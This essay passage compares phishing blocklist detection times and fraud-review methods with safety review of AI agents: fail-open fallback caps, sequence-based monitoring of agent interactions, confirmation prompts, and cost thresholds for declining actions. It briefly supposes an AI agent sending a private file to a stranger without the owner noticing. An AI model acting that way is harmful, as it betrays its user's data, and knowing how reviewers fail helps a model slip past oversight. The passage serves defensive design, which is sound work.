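Estimates of how long phishing lasts vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed whole campaigns. Its data covered more than 4.8 million people who visited phishing sites, according to Infosec Institute's *Phishing attack timeline*. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites the study's finding that the average campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim. Google's ten-minute figure is for individual sites, including other kinds of unsafe site, and one campaign can use several sites.

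Counting sites can also give a poor idea of the harm. Oest, Zhang and colleagues found that a small group of very successful campaigns accounted for 89% of victims. An operator could therefore list most sites quickly and still miss most of the harm if the few sites it listed slowly belonged to the largest campaigns. Delay weighted by the number of visitors would be a better measure than the delay for a typical site.

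Even an up-to-date blocklist can miss phishing sites that nobody has recognised as phishing. *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) tested how blocklists responded to reports of 2,862 harmless imitation phishing sites, created over nine months. The blocklists failed to detect one class of site that hid its purpose from automatic scanners. The researchers recommended letting people submit evidence when they report a site.

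*PhishLang* (2024) also found that reporting sites greatly increased detection. After the researchers reported sites that Google Safe Browsing had missed, its detection rate for one evasive group rose from 35% to 73%. For another group, the rate for SmartScreen, the protection in Microsoft's Edge browser, rose from 18% to 86%. Both systems could recognise many of these sites once someone reported them, so finding the sites was a large part of the problem.

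*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that the blocklist of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, took a median of 42.4 days and a mean of 277.3 days to detect website names. Another list, Phishing.Database, typically added the same names 64.4 days later. These times appear to start at registration, and a name may sit unused for months before an attack, so they can't be compared directly with the 21 hours of a campaign. The comparison between lists may also favour the Working Group, because it uses names that the group had already detected.

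### What carries over to AI reviewers

Stand-In Processing is a useful model for AI reviewers. An operator could write simple rules in advance for when the main reviewer is late, and cap how much the fallback may approve in a day. A coding agent might then keep editing files during an outage but delete only a few, and none on a shared server. This would limit the damage from failing open without stopping all work.

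Methods that look for patterns across several payments may also transfer to safety review. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) applies them to AI agents, using fast models to examine a sequence of interactions instead of one prompt at a time. A single request to read a file may look harmless, as a single small payment does, but a series of either can be suspicious. Tan and colleagues' test with the wrong customer showed that the reviewer also needs the right history.

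Asking the user to confirm an action works less well for AI agents than for card payments. A cardholder who gets a text message about an unfamiliar payment can usually say whether they made it, and such messages are rare. A developer may not understand what a shell command will do, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Users of coding agents can also face dozens of requests in a session.

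Payment fraud detection differs most from AI safety review in how operators learn about mistakes. A customer who loses money has a reason to report it, so a bank eventually gets labels for many of the payments it allowed. If an AI agent sends a private file to a stranger, the owner may never notice. Many operators of AI reviewers wait longer than two weeks for labels or never get them.

Banks can also express both errors in money. Suppose a fraudulent payment of amount *A* costs the bank the full amount, and wrongly declining a legitimate payment costs it *c* in lost fees and annoyed customers. If the chance of fraud is *p*, declining is cheaper when

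*p* > *c* / (*A* + *c*).

With *c* at $10, the bank should decline a $500 payment if the chance of fraud is above 2%, but a $20 payment only if it is above 33%. The same reasoning applies to whether a slower check is worth its price. Tan and colleagues put the cost of one call to their main language model at 1.82 cents. For $100 payments, the second stage would pay for itself if it prevented one extra fraud in about 5,500 calls, as long as it didn't wrongly decline more payments.

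An operator of a coding agent can make a similar calculation for lost work by estimating how long it would take to restore a branch. The harm from a leaked password depends on who finds it and what they do with it, and no refund or insurance payment measures the harm from help with a weapon. The operator still has to choose a cut-off, which implies a relative weight for the two errors, but can't check that weight against a record of past losses as a bank can.
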